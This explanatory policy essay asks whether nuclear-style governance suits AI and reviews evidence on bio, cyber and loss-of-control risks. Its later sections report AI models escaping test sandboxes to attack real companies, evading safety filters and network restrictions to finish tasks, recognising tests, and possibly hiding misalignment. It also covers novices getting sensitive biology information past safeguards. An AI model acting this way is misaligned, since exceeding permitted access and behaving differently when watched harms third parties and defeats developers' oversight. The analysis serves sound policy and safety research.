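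Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a Chatham House commentary, called the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, was less positive in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. Under the basic agreement, inspectors see what a state chooses to declare, and in the 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. Stricter rules followed, but they bind only the 140 states that have accepted them. Robichaud thinks a careful and patient cheater would probably succeed. On that view, an AI regime that some states evaded would be no worse than the nuclear one.

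António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have pointed to the IAEA as an example for regulating AI. Most objections to the idea concern what an AI agency would count and inspect.

### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that AI is not a weapon. It may make weapons of mass destruction easier to get, but so would a larger supply of physicists, and doctorates are not regulated like weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), argue that enforcing nuclear controls relies on a dividing line between civilian and military uses that AI lacks. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium and without anyone extracting plutonium from its spent fuel, so the United States can make nuclear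 energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries and ask them not to enrich uranium themselves. An AI system that helps a chemist find a new drug, however, could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

The line in nuclear law is blurrier than Klyman and Piliero suggest. The treaty allows a country to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for peaceful purposes, and Robichaud notes that a state can keep all its promises and still come within a "screw's turn" of a weapon. A regulator could also draw a line for AI by scale or capability, and exempt spam filters and hospital scheduling software.

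A state that gives up uranium enrichment loses little, because it can buy reactor fuel abroad, but one that gave up frontier AI models would lose tools for medicine, programming and research. Legislators would need much stronger evidence of danger to accept that loss than they needed to give up enrichment.

Horowitz and Kahn add that a state either has the bomb or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. An AI model's value increases gradually with its performance, so there is no obvious level at which to stop other countries. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give its creator a lasting lead, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Amodei's nuclear comparison also applies only to future systems, so he disagrees with them less about today's models than about how soon much more dangerous ones will arrive.

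### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their production. TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that chips and nuclear material have much in common, since both require heavy investment, can be counted and come from few suppliers.

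Most serious proposals for nuclear-style control therefore start with chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding commitments that inspectors can check. Another plan in Hatz's review, Chips for Peace, is named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Its members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and together restrict supplies to countries that don't join.

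Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips are scarce enough for this. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and they expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually, partly because export controls give them a reason to try. Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware.

Smuggling is the least troubling of these problems. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan ran a sophisticated illicit network for nuclear technology, yet Robichaud judges that the controls held up surprisingly well. A frontier training run also needs so many chips that a smuggler would have to succeed repeatedly.

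Progress in algorithms is harder to deal with because it keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs is set by physics and barely changes. A fixed limit on training compute would catch this year's most capable model but later miss smaller ones that can do the same things. Regulators could lower the limit, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rules. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a capability but cannot prevent it for good. Horowitz and Kahn accept that the delay is real and say the policy question is how to use it.

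### What inspectors could see

Plutonium and enriched uranium give off signals that instruments can measure, and inspectors can expose a secret plant from tiny traces. Afina and Lewis conclude that IAEA methods would not work for software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) agrees that AI models' abilities offer no equivalent to counting centrifuges or measuring isotopes. Without something to measure, an AI agency would copy the IAEA's organisation but not the knowledge that makes its findings credible. Even the chips are harder to track than uranium, because they are not radioactive and border detectors will not pick them up.

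The researcher Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz summarises, is more optimistic. He thinks verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than the verification problems states have already solved in nuclear arms control, provided inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. Robichaud likewise observes that outsiders can find and watch the server clusters used for training, but have trouble telling whether their owners use them for beneficial or harmful purposes.

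An inspector could count the chips in a declared data centre and perhaps detect a very large training run. But finding out what the new model can do would require testing it, and tests miss things. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by training it further, and standard evaluations often did not show the change.

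Inspectors also need governments to let them in. The founders of the IAEA had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but critics of a similar agency for AI say that states do not agree about the danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes such an agency alongside an agreement on chips, responds that there is a "remarkable degree of agreement" among the main powers that frontier AI could pose significant national security challenges. Governments can share that concern and still draw opposite conclusions, since a national security challenge is also a reason to get ahead of a rival.

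The number of parties to inspect depends on which models the rules cover. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models from companies and two from governments in 2023, and consider the industry too dispersed for nuclear-style control. Private ownership alone does not prevent control, since governments license airlines and reactor operators, and the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. If the rules covered only frontier models, a regulator could supervise every developer, because only a few companies can afford to train them. Rules for all models would have a much wider reach, since Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, already hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text when Özcan and colleagues wrote.

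### Copying and open-weight release

A country that helps another build a nuclear bomb has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists, and intelligence services tend to notice. Sharing an open-weight AI model only requires copying a file, which costs almost nothing. Özcan and colleagues warn that users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further. Licence terms do little to prevent prohibited uses. Meta's terms banned military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

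Closed models are safer only as long as nobody steals them. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied this case and concluded that AI developers with equally tight security would still lose their key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. Someone who stole a model's weights would have a finished product, whereas Soviet engineers still had to build a bomb from the stolen designs.

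The closer open-weight models are to the frontier, the more their release weakens control. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected it to shrink. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. They don't say how they measured it, and "publicly available" includes closed models that companies offer online. A company can monitor people who use its models online and cut them off, but it can't do this to people who have downloaded a model. However, Kapoor and Narayanan also describe open-weight models alone as only months behind.

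An American ban on open-weight releases would not widen the gap much if Chinese developers such as DeepSeek kept releasing model weights. Critics add that a ban would itself do harm, because outside researchers need a model's weights for some kinds of safety research. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers release a model openly only after showing that the risks are manageable. This would still allow most open models, but like a ban, it requires every developer near the frontier to cooperate.

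Controls on chips are still of some use after a model has spread, because running it takes hardware. They are more useful against large swarms of agents than against a single user who wants dangerous instructions. An attack by a swarm would require running thousands of copies at once, which takes a great deal of computing power, and the owners of that hardware might notice. A single user with a stolen copy can run it on rented computers and ask it about pathogens.

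### Accidents, slow harms and defence

A nuclear weapon does harm mainly when a leader decides to use it, and deterrence works by making that decision unattractive. Some feared AI harms involve no such decision, so a threat of retaliation does nothing to prevent them. Daalder notes that on three occasions models in a sealed test environment reached the internet and attacked real companies, which Anthropic learned only afterwards by checking its own logs.

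For accidents, nuclear reactors are a closer comparison than nuclear weapons. Hatz describes proposals to adopt a principle from reactor regulation called affirmative safety, which would require developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below preset limits. Other proposals would borrow from nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator responsible and requires insurance. These ideas face a problem that Robichaud identified. Engineers know what a meltdown is and which conditions lead to one, but AI researchers have not agreed on which activities are unsafe.

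Nonproliferation would not have prevented the July incidents, because any realistic scheme would allow OpenAI and Anthropic to own advanced AI. A legislator worried mainly about loss of control needs rules on how those companies train and test their models.

Other critics think the comparison draws attention to the wrong sort of harm. *Today's AI Threat* (2024), from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), compares AI to nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of climate effects that could follow a nuclear war, and says treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. It cites disinformation and political polarisation as disruptions already under way. Coral, in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also calls the nuclear analogy counter-productive and prefers the genome project as an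 example of directing a powerful technology towards public benefit. These objections are persuasive about disinformation, but they don't help a government decide what to do about a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, for which the fear of a sudden disaster is more appropriate.

AI is also more useful for defence than nuclear weapons are. Warheads protect a state from other warheads only through the threat of retaliation, whereas a software company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own programs before criminals discover them. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that security experts have had free automated tools of this kind for years, and that defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders know their own systems better. A law that kept strong models from everyone would also keep them from defenders.

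This advantage is smaller where repairs are slow. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk. Vaccines also take longer to distribute than software patches.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor brought these objections together in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which asks governments to reject nonproliferation and pursue *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that well-funded organisations can afford to train them. As costs fall, governments would have to watch ever more people to contain the technology. A society that relied on containment would also neglect its other defences, leaving it badly exposed if someone leaked a model's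 weights. If only a few companies could supply models, one flaw could affect every product built on them, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

Their alternative is to protect the targets. For cyberattacks, this means paying people who find and report software flaws, and giving hospitals, schools and power companies AI tools to test their own systems. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker uses a closed model, an open one or no AI at all.

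The 2026 essay also objects to nonproliferation on grounds of liberty. To enforce it, a government would have to control open-weight models and access to the strongest closed ones, and might go on to restrict publications and the movement of researchers. The essay asks supporters to say where they would stop. It cites the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The essay also cites Senator Dianne Feinstein's proposal, after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, to criminalise putting bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which is now section 842(p).

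Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is persuasive for capabilities that will spread whatever governments do. If a ban delays an attacker's access by only a few months, better security will protect hospitals more in the long run. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early government testing of models could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. A government can restrict a new model for six months and use the time to repair the systems that the model endangers. Restriction and resilience compete for money and political attention, but a government can adopt most resilience measures without giving up chip controls.

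Their case also depends on how bad the first disaster would be. Resilience works only if society survives the disaster and can learn from it, which would not be true if an AI system permanently escaped human control. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that risk as speculative, and they believe that developers and users would notice and correct dangerous behaviour in less important tasks first. They concede that some resilience measures, such as encouraging open-weight releases, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. People who think superintelligence is close have no reason to accept that added risk in exchange for resilience.

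Resilience is also hard to put into practice because it requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American record as underwhelming. If Congress will not fund resilience, the alternative to nonproliferation is doing very little.

### The Baruch Plan and the states that never built the bomb

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority that controlled the raw materials and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to research that Hatz reviews, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system of control was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it had any. Robichaud quotes a later Soviet foreign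 minister, Andrei Gromyko, who was certain that Stalin would not have given up a bomb of his own and did not expect Truman to give up his. Daalder says the plan failed because it asked the only nuclear power to give up its advantage in exchange for a promise, which explains why Americans might have hesitated but not why the Soviet Union refused.

China could object to some American AI proposals on the same grounds. Amodei's plan combines coordination with Beijing and limits on China's chips, and Chinese leaders may well read it as an offer to freeze the race while they are losing it. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and neither wanted more nuclear states. They doubt the major powers will agree on AI until those powers have a comparable understanding of what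 a stable balance would look like.

More encouragingly, nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than American officials feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. After India's test in 1974, the Central Intelligence Agency named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow. Since then only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads. Robichaud attributes this mainly to the many governments that could have built a bomb but chose not to, because an ally promised to protect them, because export controls and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made building one harder and riskier, or because they came to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate.

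Those reasons apply only partly to AI. A country that wants a bomb for security can accept an ally's protection instead, but an alliance can't replace the income and scientific progress that the country expects from AI. Restraint is more plausible for the narrow class of systems that their own developers couldn't control, since a government gains nothing from building one. Governments would first have to believe that the danger is real, and the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped persuade them of the danger of nuclear weapons.

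The nuclear rules also took about three decades to become strict, as Robichaud shows. He finds this reassuring, because it means weak early rules can improve. On Amodei's timetable, AI would develop too quickly for that. And the nuclear rules restrained countries seeking the weapons much better than countries that already had them. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other.

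### Are the rules on biology a closer model?

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, thinks biology offers a better example. Javorsky argues in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* (2023) that rival superpowers agreed to ban biological weapons because they were accessible and impossible to control, and therefore useless for winning an arms race. Biologists kept working under strict safety rules, and the field still produced a new type of vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nuclear power, by contrast, never recovered from the bomb and the later accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

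AI resembles biology in the ways it least resembles nuclear weapons. A germ can multiply from a tiny sample, the same techniques can be used to treat people or to kill them, and a dangerous organism can escape from a laboratory by accident. Klyman and Piliero suggest that developers of powerful models should assess the risks in secure facilities before deploying them, as some biologists must before they make a pathogen more dangerous. They also suggest sorting AI laboratories into tiers by risk.

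The Biological Weapons Convention, however, is a weak model for an AI treaty, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union was able to run a secret weapons programme under it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also looks for lessons in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit private chemical plants. That is closer to what an AI agency would have to do, since companies own most of the large data centres.

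The critics who reject the nuclear comparison still favor fairly strict regulation. Afina and Lewis recommend something like the Food and Drug Administration, with audits, risk assessments and release in stages. Horowitz and Kahn cite the same agency, along with the international bodies for aviation and telecommunications. Amodei also wants government to be able to block a model's release. They could all support a law requiring testing while disagreeing about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons.

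### Before and after release

Controls on training are the most like nuclear controls. Training an advanced model requires many chips, which come from few suppliers, and a data centre that is hard to hide, and few companies can afford it. A government also knows whom to hold responsible until the developer releases the model or someone steals it. The controls would have to cover a company's internal use of its models, because models can do damage while their developers are still testing them.

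Once a model is released, its differences from plutonium make it harder to control. If the weights are public, people can copy the model without leaving a trace and remove its safeguards. They can also use it for thousands of lawful purposes, which makes a general ban unattractive. A closed model is easier to control because the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But other developers can still publish an equally capable model some months later.

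## How strong is the evidence of catastrophic risk?

Strict controls on AI would be costly, so the case for them depends on how likely they are to prevent a disaster. Legislators are mostly concerned about three scenarios: a terrorist using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, an attacker using it to cripple a country's computer systems, and an AI system escaping human control. Researchers have tested parts of each scenario but have never seen one happen in full. Predictions of these disasters therefore rely partly on inference, much more so for human extinction than for a serious cyberattack.

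### Biological and chemical weapons

By early 2025 AI models were answering some difficult biology questions better than specialists. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The worry is that amateurs could use this expertise to cause harm. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much an AI system raises a person's ability to do something harmful beyond what search engines and other existing tools already allow.

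*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of uplift in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

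The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate reverse genetics, the technique of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, chosen before the trial began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

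So few successes also make it hard to rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may thus have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their success rate, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

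Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. They had more trouble assembling DNA, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because keeping cells free of contamination is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

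The trial provides little evidence about the models of 2026, which are much more capable. Participants also had an easier job than a terrorist would in some respects, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and separate, simplified tasks, whereas a terrorist would need to find the equipment and put the steps together. But a terrorist group could take longer than eight weeks and recruit a biologist. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

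The same generation of models helped much more with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. The comparison with experts may overstate the novices' advantage, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice directing them, so the participants were not using the models' full abilities. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

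The two studies suggest that AI in 2025 was much better at supplying knowledge than manual skill. If so, people who already have laboratory skills may gain the most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, makes a similar point about people with basic university training, who can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of novices would miss this effect. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That statement does not establish whether any of them wanted a weapon.

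Public trials of newer models are scarce. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small one from November, in which the developer, Reflection, compared how well its new model and an existing one, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Because it compared two AI models, it also cannot show how much either helps beyond what an internet search provides. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

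For the strongest models of 2026, legislators have to rely mostly on what the developers report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines the two thresholds the company uses. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

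Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 finding is partly a precaution. In July Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 passed CB-1, but that it was applying the corresponding protections anyway. Anthropic has also become less certain that its models fall below CB-2. In June it called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, again put the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

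In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's November assessment of its next model, which also fell short of CB-2. In one exercise, participants worked for up to 16 hours on a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the participants' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, while work done with Opus 5.5, a model from September, would take 8.4 days to reproduce unaided. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model overestimated how original its ideas were and cited literature that was only loosely relevant. The model seems to make capable people much faster without yet supplying the judgement of a leading specialist.

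Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have reached that threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic's finding depends heavily on tests that people have to run. Such tests are slow to repeat for every new model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* tries to make the standard more precise. Its criteria count uplift only in scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, and measure how often users who follow a model's instructions would succeed in producing and deploying a weapon. A shared standard of this kind would matter to legislators because the company that wants to sell a model now also decides whether it is too dangerous.

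The trials all concern biology. A chemical attacker would have to produce all of the poison, because it does not multiply. After making the agent, either kind of attacker would still have to keep it stable, spread it and avoid arrest. The evidence supports concern about a deadly attack by people with some training, but none of the trials measured the chance that such an attack would succeed. Human extinction would require a pathogen to reach and kill almost everyone, including those on remote islands and those who had sealed themselves off.

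### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, more of the evidence comes from watching AI systems attempt them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into. Anthropic concluded from the institute's tests and its own that Opus 5 was a better attacker than Opus 4.8 but a worse one than Mythos 5. Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws in software but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, and an attacker needs both skills. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, where staff may notice an intruder and cut off access.

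Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published software flaws in a test. Rediscovery is weaker evidence than discovery, since a model may have seen a description of an old flaw in its training data. A security firm, which Anthropic did not name, provided stronger evidence when it said that every other frontier model it had tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. An engineer at Mozilla, which uses Mythos's results to repair its Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of its predecessor.

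In September 2026 OpenAI rated the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level on its own scale. Its 2025 safety framework reserved that level for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The rating describes what OpenAI thinks the model can do, not how much damage an attack would cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, also from September, reports no sign that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. But Anthropic uses different categories, so legislators cannot rank the two models by comparing the companies' verdicts.

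The July incidents were more alarming than any test score because the models broke into real companies' systems. The incidents support the claim that AI can carry out serious cyberattacks, but they do not show that such attacks could kill large numbers of people.

Past cyberattacks have caused large financial losses but few known deaths. The NotPetya malware of 2017 disrupted shipping, drug production and government offices in several countries, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion, but there was no known mass loss of life. In 2024 criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and a hospital trust later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. To kill thousands, an attack would have to disable something people cannot live without, such as heating in a severe winter, for longer than operators need to restore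 it or switch to manual control.

AI could make this more likely by attacking many systems at once and breaking in again after each repair. Nobody has measured how well a country's engineers would cope with such an attack. An attack that killed no one could still do enough damage to count as catastrophic, as in Amodei's example of a swarm that takes over the internet.

### Loss of control

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users in ways they cannot stop. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 meet only the first part of that definition. The companies were testing how well their models could hack, but the models attacked outside organisations that were not the intended targets. Once the developers found out, they could still shut the models down.

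In July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misaligned* models, meaning models with goals or behaviour that people did not intend, as very low. By September it had raised the rating to low, because the incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic also monitored Opus 5 and found that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to reach a service it had no right to use. Anthropic judged that the model did so to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

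That distinction matters a great deal for assessing extinction risk. A model that breaks rules to complete a task might stop once the task is done or someone withdraws it. A system that could end human control would have to keep pursuing its aim after people had noticed and tried to stop it, which would require money, computing power and copies of itself outside their reach. The incidents do not show a model doing this, but they do show that a developer can misjudge how well it has contained a model, and that models will cross a boundary when doing so helps with the task. Amodei's argument that the same behaviour would be catastrophic in a more capable system is plausible, but it is a forecast.

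Anthropic has since tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios set in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed environment for running software. The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Better training may explain the fall. But Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than any earlier recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. It may have behaved well partly because it recognised a test, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

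This problem affects nearly all the reassuring evidence about loss of control, since most of it comes from tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding their actions and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also acknowledges that models may hide their actions better and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow. The low rating is therefore the developer's informed judgement, which outsiders cannot check by repeating a calculation.

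People also disagree about how fast the danger is growing. Anthropic wrote in September that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. Mowshowitz cites an outside estimate from November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic could no longer say with confidence that it was below its own threshold. Faster development would leave people less time to notice and correct a problem.

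### Would a capable AI seek power?

Since the incidents fall so far short of extinction, the case for existential risk relies on an argument about what more capable systems would do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the years up to 2070:

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make plans and act on them.
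- People will have strong incentives to build them.
- Systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that matter a great deal.
- The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth claims depend on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that many different goals give an agent the same reasons to seek power. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to win at chess would both benefit from more computers, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off. Both could therefore have reasons to seek power without hating people or valuing power for its own sake.

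Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for extinction risk depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

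Defenders of the argument reply that training often gives machines the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, came to prefer collecting keys. Thorstad agrees that such errors will continue but thinks most would be minor. A system that slightly overvalued green tea, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care very little whether humanity was disempowered, or value something else so much that it accepted that outcome.

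Thorstad adds that many of the famous examples involve very simple programs, while language models understand much about human morality. Stuart Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

That test shows that the model knew the right answer, but not that it would act on it. A deceptive system would give the same reply, as Thorstad's own discussion of hidden goals implies. The models in the July incidents could probably also have explained why they should not break into a stranger's computers. Their behaviour supports a modest form of instrumental convergence, in which a system acquires access it was not given because doing so helps with the task. It does not support the catastrophic form that Thorstad criticises.

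Thorstad may also be asking for more than the argument needs. Carlsmith's fourth claim is about *some* misaligned systems, while Thorstad looks for proof about a wide range of agents. If a single system could disempower humanity, it would not matter that most others were harmless. But a defender who replies this way has to explain why such a system would arise and why people, helped by the harmless systems, could not stop it.

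Some researchers have tried to prove the point mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) model power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. They aim to show that for most reward functions, in a technical sense of "most", an agent gains power by keeping its options open, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Thorstad argues that results of this kind also fail to establish the claim of catastrophic risk. One reason for caution is that a theorem about most mathematically possible goals does not describe the goals that developers train into their systems.

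Thorstad's critique leaves the conclusion unproven but does not show that it is false. It is a good reason to reject the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building capable machines, but a much weaker reason to stop testing for power-seeking. His objection relies on future systems having values that restrain them, and developers still have trouble checking those values.

### What experts believe and why they disagree

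Open letters cannot show how common a view is among experts, since people choose whether to sign. Surveys are better evidence, though their results depend on the wording. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

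The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap, but the answers do not look carefully calculated. They show that concern about extinction is common in the field, but they are poor evidence that the true probability is 5 per cent rather than 1 or 20.

Experts also differ from other forecasters. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median estimate among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, was 0.38 per cent. Both surveys predate the AI agents and incidents of 2026.

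In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared 77 people's forecasts of the Cambridge laboratory trial with its results. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it; the actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, although the groups were too small to rank reliably. Experts can also underestimate AI, and Parry and colleagues note that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

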